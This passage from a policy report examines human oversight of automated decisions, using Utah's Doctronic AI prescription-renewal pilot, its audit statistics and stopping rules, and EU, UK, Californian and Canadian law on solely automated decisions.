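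| Decision | Fallback | Harm the fallback can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Pull over and stop | Another vehicle may hit a car that has stopped in a live lane |
| Share trading | Cancel open orders and stop | The firm keeps the positions it already holds, and a sudden exit may disturb the market |
| Reporting a chest X-ray | Send the film to a radiologist | The patient waits, perhaps for weeks if there are too few radiologists |
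| Deciding a benefit claim | Refuse, pay or postpone | The claimant goes without money, or receives money that the agency may later reclaim |

Stopping is usually safe for a car, though not everywhere. Shutting down a trading system can also be unsafe, so the EU rules on *Resilience of Trading Systems* require firms to be able to do it without creating disorderly trading. Stopping the car or shutting down the trading system in this way at least keeps the machine from adding to the harm.

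Refusing a benefit harms a person who qualifies for it. If an agency programs its software to refuse every uncertain claim, claimants bear the harm of that uncertainty. When the person already receives the benefit, the agency can keep paying until a caseworker decides, and accept that it will sometimes overpay. A new claimant has no payment to continue, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal until the decision is made.

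Suspending a worker's account can cause harm, and so can leaving it open. Leaving it open protects the worker's income and is a reasonable default when the software suspects a minor breach of the rules. But if a passenger has accused a driver of assault, leaving the account open could endanger the next passenger. The company could suspend the account at once and keep paying the driver while a person investigates, which limits the harm to the driver and to passengers.

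For many of these decisions, the least harmful fallback is a person, who must be available when the software stops. The benefits agency in the earlier example would need about 21 caseworkers if a person spent 20 minutes on every claim. It needs only about one if its monitor refers just 5% of claims to a person, but it needs all 21 at once if a fault takes the software out of service.

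## Staged release and later audits: the Utah prescription trial

An organisation can withdraw human review in stages, using the evidence from each stage to justify the next. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, which uses an AI service called Doctronic, tests this approach.

State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive some state rules for a company while it collects evidence, and it did so for Doctronic. The trial began in January 2026.

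### Which prescriptions the system may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the Office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic all signed it in October 2025. Doctronic may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a treatment or change a dose. A request goes through these steps:

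1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
3. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and tests.
4. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician.
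5. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners, and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, and depression. It leaves out controlled substances. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

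The system relies on the patient's answers and a record of dispensed drugs, not the full medical record. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, gives the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient's condition has often changed after six months.

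The Office considered requiring access to medical records but recommended only encouraging patients to share them. A strict rule would have made renewals harder to get for people without a regular doctor. The Office also argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which full records matter most. That argument is weak, because the same memo describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and the list includes both drugs.

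The memo proposed tighter limits on some drugs. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the drug list. For three blood thinners, it would require questions about bleeding before each renewal and a physician visit after about 90 days. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, later reported that one drug had been removed from the list.

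### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Only phases two and three involve fully automated decisions.

Public accounts disagree about how the first 250 cases are counted. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today, in an email quoted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026), that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement instead refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and doesn't mention classes. The medication list has nine classes, so counting by class would mean up to 2,250 reviews.

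The choice matters most for uncommon drugs. Five of the 192 drugs reduce blood clotting. If every drug were equally popular and each patient renewed one, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of these. Even if a physician approved all of their renewals, that would provide little evidence about blood thinners. Counting by class would be a better test. The Office's director can change the review plan in writing, so officials may have adopted that rule after signing.

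Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10% of cases, but under the agreement, physicians must review every renewal for those 1,000 patients, and sampling begins only in phase three.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician considered renewal appropriate.

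The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommends renewal and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| System recommends renewal and only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| System recommends renewal and neither physician agrees | 22 |
| System refers the case and the physician agrees | 193 |
| System refers the case and the physician thinks it overcautious | 87 |

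Without review before dispatch, patients would receive all 720 recommended renewals, including the 22 that neither physician would have approved on the information available. Those 22 are not necessarily harmful, since a missing test result might turn out to be normal, but the physicians had a chance to ask for the result.

The second review raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%, but it could not have lowered it, because the second physicians looked only at cases where the first had objected. If they had also read the other 91%, they would probably have objected to some of them. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites only the 97% and calls the results "very reasonable". The state told the licensing board that reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other. Testing that claim fairly would require two physicians to judge the same random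 set of cases without seeing each other's answers.

Doctronic's own physicians did the scoring. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The uncertainty in the agreement rate depends on that number, so the table shows 95% confidence intervals for three possible totals.

| Recommended renewals reviewed | Interval around 91% | Interval around 97% |
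|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% to 95% | 92% to 99% |
| 180 | 86% to 94% | 93% to 99% |
| 1,000 | 89% to 93% | 96% to 98% |

The middle row assumes 250 requests, with the system recommending renewal in 72% of them. The intervals treat every case as independent, but Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

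The intervals also can't account for what the reviewers didn't know, since the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about an ulcer, or the patient forgot to mention it, the physician would see the same incomplete history and might approve the same mistake. More reviews of this kind would not reveal such a common-cause failure. The state could look for it by having clinicians re-interview some patients, or by comparing a sample of renewals with full medical records.

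About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its system and the physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". These findings offer some reassurance about severity, but physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the system and its reviewers together.

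### How far the trial had got by late 2026

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. Around August, seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare described the trial as still in phase one. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covered Doctronic alongside three other AI pilots in the state. The agreement's first 12 months ended later that month, and it could be extended once, by up to a year.

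The latest clear evidence therefore puts the trial in phase one. The state may be waiting for better results. The Utah Department of Commerce promised the licensing board in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, regardless of the number of patients. Until the trial moves past phase one, it can show how well the system performs with a reviewer, but not what happens to patients without one.

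### The case for stopping and the case for going on

The licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called for the trial to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, because patients may need a different dose or may have developed side effects. Without a reassessment, they could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

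The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that a physician reviewed every renewal, so the trial already met the normal standard of care. This was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it did not address the board's objection to the later phases, in which the physician's approval would no longer come first.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, welcomed several of the trial's safeguards. But Mello found little evidence of the system's performance before launch, and no plans for an independent evaluation afterwards or for publishing Doctronic's own evaluation. Mello also questioned terms of service that disclaimed Doctronic's liability.

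The main evidence before launch was a study by Doctronic's own scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that the analysis helped inform the state's decision. But treating a new complaint is different from reviewing a drug the patient has taken for two years, so a high match rate in urgent care doesn't show that the system will detect when a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

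Utah has since addressed part of Mello's criticism. It published the five-month summary and began an independent evaluation, and its slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. The American College of Physicians (2026) wants more than the state has promised. In June, it told the board that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe.

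The state also commissioned or received a report from a third-party "red team", a group of testers who try to make a system misbehave. They found potential vulnerabilities when users were adversarial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. But the line between typical and adversarial users is not always clear, since a patient who hides a new symptom to avoid an appointment may exploit the same weakness as a hacker.

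Supporters of the trial point to the harm from delayed renewals. All but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also cites an estimate that failing to take prescribed medicines contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for a doctor may be worse off than one whose renewal nobody reviewed.

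The existing system is not always careful either. The Office notes that busy clinics often approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. It acknowledges that a local pharmacist may know the patient, whereas an online chatbot does not.

This is a strong argument for making renewals easier, but the figure of 125,000 deaths greatly overstates what the trial could prevent. Pavelle attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulty in getting prescriptions, but that share includes people who can't afford their drugs, and automatic renewal won't help them pay. The Office reported that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. To judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, it would have to compare patients who use Doctronic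 with similar patients who use the normal route, counting both missed doses and unsafe renewals.

### How many errors an audit would find

In phase three, the safety case would rest heavily on a monthly sample. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions in a year and 20 of the renewals are harmful errors. If physicians review a random share *s* of renewals, and there are *k* harmful errors, the chance that none of the errors falls in the sample is about:

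(1 − *s*)ᵏ

| Harmful errors in the year | 5% sample misses all of them | 10% sample misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 60 | 5% | 0.2% |

With 20 errors, a 5% sample would include one on average and a 10% sample would include two. The agreement permits any share from 5% to 10%, and choosing 5% instead of 10% could triple the chance that a year's audit finds no errors.

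These figures assume that physicians recognise every error in the sample. If they recognise only 60%, a 5% sample is equivalent to a 3% sample reviewed perfectly, and the chance of missing all 20 errors is 54%. For a 10% sample, the chance is 29%, compared with 12% under perfect review.

An audit can find more errors with the same number of reviews by concentrating on higher-risk drugs. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners, steroids and other higher-risk drugs, and account for 12 of the 20 errors. A 5% audit covers 500 renewals. If physicians use 300 of those reviews on the higher-risk group and 200 on the rest, they will find nearly four errors on average instead of one, and the chance of missing all 20 falls from 36% to about 1%.

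This only works if the team has identified the risky group correctly. If all 20 errors were among the other 9,000 renewals, the weighted audit would miss all of them 64% of the time, which is worse than a simple random sample. The team therefore needs to keep a random sample of ordinary cases to test its beliefs about where the risk is.

The estimate of total errors also has to correct for the sample's weighting toward higher-risk cases. Physicians reviewed 300 of the 1,000 higher-risk cases, so each error found there represents about three, while each error in the ordinary sample represents 45. An audit that found four harmful errors in the higher-risk sample and one in the ordinary sample would suggest about 58 in the year, although an estimate based on so few errors would be very rough.

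The agreement includes some targeted checks. Doctronic must conduct a quarterly analysis of the cases its system escalated to physicians, and a language model reviews every conversation. The quarterly analysis can show whether the system is overcautious, but it misses dangerous renewals, because the system did not escalate those cases. The language model's review includes them, but it may miss the same problems that the system missed. It may be most useful for choosing extra cases for physicians to read.

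### Rules for advancing and stopping

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how closely its decisions match those of physicians and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, but it doesn't set a score that Doctronic must reach. Either the Office or the company can end the trial at any time for any reason. This gives the state ample power to intervene but doesn't commit it to doing so.

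A later Utah trial, of Nolla Health's system for issuing initial acne prescriptions, has firmer rules. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's plan. Two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the cases of up to 500 patients after the prescriptions are issued, at least weekly. In the final stage, they review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

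Doctronic's results show why such a rule must also define agreement. Its system scored 91% on the first physician's judgement, which would fail a 95% threshold, and 97% after rescoring, which would pass.

Even a well-defined rule can give the wrong result when the sample is small. A system that physicians would agree with 91% of the time in the long run has about a 10% chance of reaching 95% agreement in its first 100 cases, and one with a true rate of 97% has an 8% chance of falling short. Rare harms are even harder to detect. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a serious error show only that the rate is probably below 1.2%. A system that makes 20 harmful errors per 10,000 renewals has a 61% chance of making none in its first 250 and an 8% chance of making none in its first 1,250.

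A stopping rule states in advance what result will halt the system. Suppose the state would tolerate inappropriate renewals for 0.5% of patients in phase two, or about five in 1,000. It could decide to restore review before dispatch as soon as physicians found the tenth inappropriate renewal.

| True rate of inappropriate renewals | Chance of reaching ten in 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% |
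| 1% | 54% |
| 2% | More than 99% |

The rule would rarely stop an acceptable system and would almost always stop one four times as dangerous as the state wanted. However, it would fail nearly half the time to stop one twice as dangerous as the state wanted. A lower limit would catch more of these systems but also halt more acceptable ones. The state might reasonably stop a system and investigate after a single death or life-threatening bleed.

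Deciding the limit beforehand matters because people can always find an explanation for the latest error. By phase three, patients depend on the service, the company has planned around it, and officials have defended it in public, so all of them have reasons to treat a tenth error as an exception.

The rule also has to cover changes to the system. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overcautious. That could prevent some of the 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 requests, but it could also approve some of the 193 cases that physicians thought the system was right to refer. The 91% agreement rate would not apply to the new version. Pavelle also hopes to add more drugs, including GLP-1s for weight loss and diabetes.

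Mello calls this danger "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first faced. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello still considers most of the drugs in the trial low risk. A sensible precaution would be to return each new drug, and any version of the tool with a looser threshold, to review before dispatch while the rest of the service continues.

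### Harm that a later review cannot undo

Retrospective review can protect the current patient only if it happens before the harm does. If a physician spots an unsafe renewal on the same day, the pharmacy may be able to cancel it. A week later, the physician can still tell the patient to stop taking a 90-day supply, which may be soon enough for a drug that slowly damages the kidneys but too late for a patient with an ulcer taking a blood thinner. In phase three, a monthly audit of a 30-day renewal could take place after the patient has taken the last pill, and the audit would not cover most renewals.

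Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Other clinicians could provide some of the missing review, but they may not know about the renewal. The physician who first prescribed the drug receives no alert, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic sends the information to the pharmacy database and relies on patients to tell their doctors. Alerting that physician would be a simple extra safeguard, since they may remember a test result or diagnosis that the chatbot was not given.

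Some harm wouldn't show up in an audit even if physicians reviewed every renewal. Mello points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up. If a woman renewed her blood-pressure tablets online and got the right drug, the auditor would mark the renewal as correct, even if she had missed an appointment at which her doctor would have found a lump.

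## What the law requires when no person decides

Utah had to waive some of its own rules before Doctronic's software could renew prescriptions. The EU and UK have general rules for decisions that software makes alone. EU data protection law prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, while UK law now permits most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

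### The EU's prohibition with exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan normally qualifies, and recommending a film does not. An organisation may still let software make a significant decision alone in any of these situations:

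- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People mostly use these rights after the decision has taken effect.

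The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data. A hospital that lets software report X-rays without human review generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it can't rely on a contract with the patient.

Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 of the GDPR was a ban or a right that people had to invoke. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

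The same ruling widened the meaning of "decision". A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

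The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to account to the applicant for a score it had not calculated and could not explain. SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have much weaker duties to the applicant because it would not count as having made a decision.

Under the ruling, a credit score can fall under Article 22 even when a loan officer makes the final decision. But the Court didn't say how strongly a lender must draw on the score for Article 22 to apply. This case was easy because the German court that referred it had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. A lender that follows the score 80% of the time would be harder to judge, because its officers might be copying the score or might be reading every file and usually reaching the same conclusion. To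 show that its officers decide, the lender would need records of what they read and why they sometimes disagreed with the score.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, calls it the second-largest penalty under the GDPR.

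The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were closed. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

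The alleged fraud included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips the driver did not intend to complete. Either pattern can have an innocent explanation. For example, a driver may take a longer route because the police have closed a road, and software that has data only on the route and the fare could mistake this for fraud.

Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. It told reporters that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports a slightly different defence, that Uber no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. Uber also says that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. The EDPB confirms that Uber has stopped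 the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

The argument about brief suspensions could matter on appeal, because Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects. A driver who loses access for ten minutes has a weaker claim than one who loses a week's income. But the article sets no minimum duration, and a driver who depends on Uber for a living can't work on the platform while the account is closed. The argument also doesn't help Uber with permanent deactivations, where the two sides dispute what happened.

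### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would state when a significant decision "may be" based solely on automated processing, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to one. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

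The change to the contract exception could have the greater practical effect. A member of staff could easily decide whether to offer someone a €10-a-month phone contract, so on a strict reading the phone company doesn't need software to decide alone. Under the Commission's wording, the availability of staff would no longer prevent the company from relying on the exception. In *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

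The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the change to Article 22 in its first compromise text in February 2026, then restored part of it in a second text in April. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the removal. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the April text, says that the text preserves the prohibition and leaves the three exceptions unchanged. The April text moved the Commission's point about contracts to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that come before a law's binding articles. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft from May, keeps this arrangement and adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive.

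Supporters of reform were disappointed for the opposite reason. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that much of what remained of the Commission's reforms had ended up in recitals and guidance, which can influence how courts read a law but don't bind them. The influence on Article 22 could still be considerable. The binding text would keep the word "necessary", but the recital would state that a decision can be necessary even when a person could make it. The Council's version therefore keeps the form of the prohibition but could widen the exception most useful to businesses.

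None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, which covers personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments proposed by members of the Parliament. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

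### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

A British phone company can now base an automated refusal on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, and no longer needs one of the three EU exceptions. But it must tell applicants about significant decisions that software makes alone, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

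The UK still prohibits fully automated significant decisions that use health data or other sensitive data, with exceptions. A hospital generally needs a patient's explicit consent, or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest, before software alone can make a significant decision about that patient. The reform therefore changes much more for lenders and employers than for hospitals.

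The new articles also define a solely automated decision more clearly, as one made with "no meaningful human involvement." Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. They also need the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated.

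Many of the reviewers in the experiments on risk scores and hiring would struggle to meet this test. Ministers could tighten or loosen it without a new Act, because Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The British approach gives companies less reason than the EU's to exaggerate what a human reviewer does. In the EU, adding a reviewer may make an unlawful decision lawful, whereas in the UK the decision is often lawful anyway and adding a reviewer only exempts the company from the safeguards. But these safeguards mostly depend on the person affected to act. A tenant who never learns that software rejected their application can't contest the result, and someone who has already lost a home may gain little from winning a challenge later.

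### The AI Act's oversight by design

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many that organisations use in employment, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
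- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system safely

Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't make clear whether those people must review every output.

Article 14 can be read as requiring human oversight of individual decisions. It refers to interpreting the output and to deciding "in any particular situation" not to use it, and a caseworker who never sees a benefit refusal can do neither. The article's purpose also supports this reading, because it aims to protect fundamental rights, and a wrong refusal harms one person even if the monthly figures look good.

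On the other reading, people may oversee the system as a whole, because Article 14 requires that they be able to intervene, not that they approve each output. Oversight has to match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, which implies that some high-risk systems will act with considerable autonomy. People may also "reverse" an output, a word that makes most sense if the output has already taken effect.

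The best evidence for this second reading is a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Lawmakers would have had little need for this rule if Article 14 already required a person to review every output of every high-risk system.

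System-level oversight therefore fits the text better, but an organisation must still deal with individual errors. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims a month while one official watches a chart of average approval rates. The official can stop the system but has no practical way to find and override a particular wrong refusal. An agency relying on this reading would at least need a way to bring doubtful cases to the official's attention.

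Courts have not been able to settle the question because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that, under amendments agreed in May, they will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment, education and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts or toys. The Commission says the delay is meant to allow technical standards and other support to be ready first.

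Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only some of the systems in which no person reviews each output. Share-trading programs are not on the Act's high-risk list, and separate vehicle-safety laws govern driverless cars. For systems that use personal data, Article 14 applies alongside Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender could build excellent oversight into its credit software and still break the GDPR if none of the GDPR's exceptions allowed the software to decide alone.

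### California's rule for employers

California has adopted a narrower prohibition. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It adds a new part to the state's Labor Code, starting at section 1520 (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026).

The Act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. The version of the bill before the Assembly in June also named deactivation, which is what platforms such as Uber call closing a worker's account, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026).

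The Act also regulates decisions that involve a person. According to Bot Mutiny's *California bans AI-only firing decisions with No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, an employer who relies "primarily" on AI must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews or personnel files. The worker must receive written notice that the employer primarily used AI, a description of the data involved and the name of a person who can explain the decision.

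Requiring a reviewer to consider other information is better than requiring only a signature. If software gives a warehouse worker a low productivity score, a reviewer who opens the personnel file may find that the worker was recovering from an injury. The protection is weaker if the manager's evaluation in that file was based on the score, because both would contain the same error.

Employers may also argue about the word "primarily". A manager could try to avoid both the corroboration and notice requirements by saying that the score was one factor among several. A worker who received no notice would find it hard to prove otherwise.

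### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government bases its requirements for human involvement on how much harm a decision could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds federal departments but not private companies. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels.

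| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | Moderate impact, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | High impact, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high impact, permanent and irreversible | A person |

The level comes from a percentage score, and Level III starts just above 50%. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards gets a 15% deduction from that score. A system with a score of 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. This resembles the reasoning in a safety case, in which other controls can make up for the missing reviewer. But the questionnaire gives credit for having safeguards such as testing and consultation, without measuring whether they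 reduce errors as much as a reviewer would.

The directive covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, so a department can't avoid it by adding a reviewer, as a company may try to do with Article 22.

### How a token reviewer changes the legal position

Suppose a delivery platform's software flags 2,000 accounts for suspension every day, and the platform hires one person to approve the suspensions. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 14.4 seconds for each account. Almost every suspension goes ahead as it would have without a reviewer, but the platform can now say that a person made the decision.

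| Rules | What brings a decision within them | What the platform, or an agency doing the same, could claim after adding the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated and significant | The prohibition no longer applies |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | The decision is significant and has no meaningful human involvement | The safeguards are no longer compulsory |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system is high-risk | The rules still apply, but the reviewer provides the oversight |
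| California, SB 947 | The employer relies solely or primarily on AI | The ban on sole reliance no longer applies |
| Canada's directive | A federal system makes or assists an administrative decision | The rules still apply, but a person makes the final decision |

Regulators and courts can reject an organisation's claim that a person was involved in a decision. European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that organisations can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted that Uber's staff reviewed the cases, but the appeal court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

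That remedy came only after the drivers had sued and appealed. A driver can't see whether a reviewer spent fourteen seconds or forty minutes on the case. If anyone has records of this, the platform does, but it has no reason to collect evidence that its reviewers are ineffective.

The AI Act and the Canadian directive avoid part of this problem because they cover a system whether or not it has a reviewer, but a weak reviewer can still be enough to satisfy them. The AI Act also exempts a system on its high-risk list from the high-risk rules if the system only does preparatory work for a person's assessment and poses no significant risk, although systems that profile people never qualify. A company could describe its software as preparatory even when the person who receives the output nearly always accepts it.

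The loophole also penalises lenders that are open about letting software decide. They have to meet the full rules, while a competitor with the same software and a hurried clerk may claim to be exempt. Lawmakers could reduce this difference by basing the rules on a decision's effect, as Canada does, and by making organisations prove that their reviewers contribute something. Records of how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch would provide that proof. A clerk's review that caught only 5 of 100 planted errors could hardly count as meaningful involvement.

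### Why a lawful decision may be unsafe, and a safe one unlawful

Article 22 doesn't set a maximum error rate, so compliance with it isn't evidence that a system is safe. A hospital that obtains its patients' explicit consent and offers them all the required rights can comply even if its software misses far more tumours than the hospital meant to tolerate. Laws on medical devices and negligence may cover that failure.

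A system can also be safe enough and still unlawful. If fraud-detection software wrongly suspended one driver in 10,000 and experienced staff wrongly suspended ten, using the software without review would still break Article 22 unless an exception applied. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that another of the state's new laws keeps licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings. Software would be barred from making the decisions this law reserves for clinicians even if it outperformed them in every trial.

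Rules against fully automated decisions may lead to more errors, but preventing errors is only one of their purposes. A driver accused of fraud has an interest in being heard by someone who can respond to an explanation, even if the software is usually right. Lawmakers may also want a rule they can enforce before anyone has reliable accuracy figures. Both are reasonable grounds for a prohibition, but neither shows that a human reviewer makes decisions more accurate.

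Legality can also change when the risk doesn't. Utah's waiver did not change how likely Doctronic's software was to miss a stomach ulcer.

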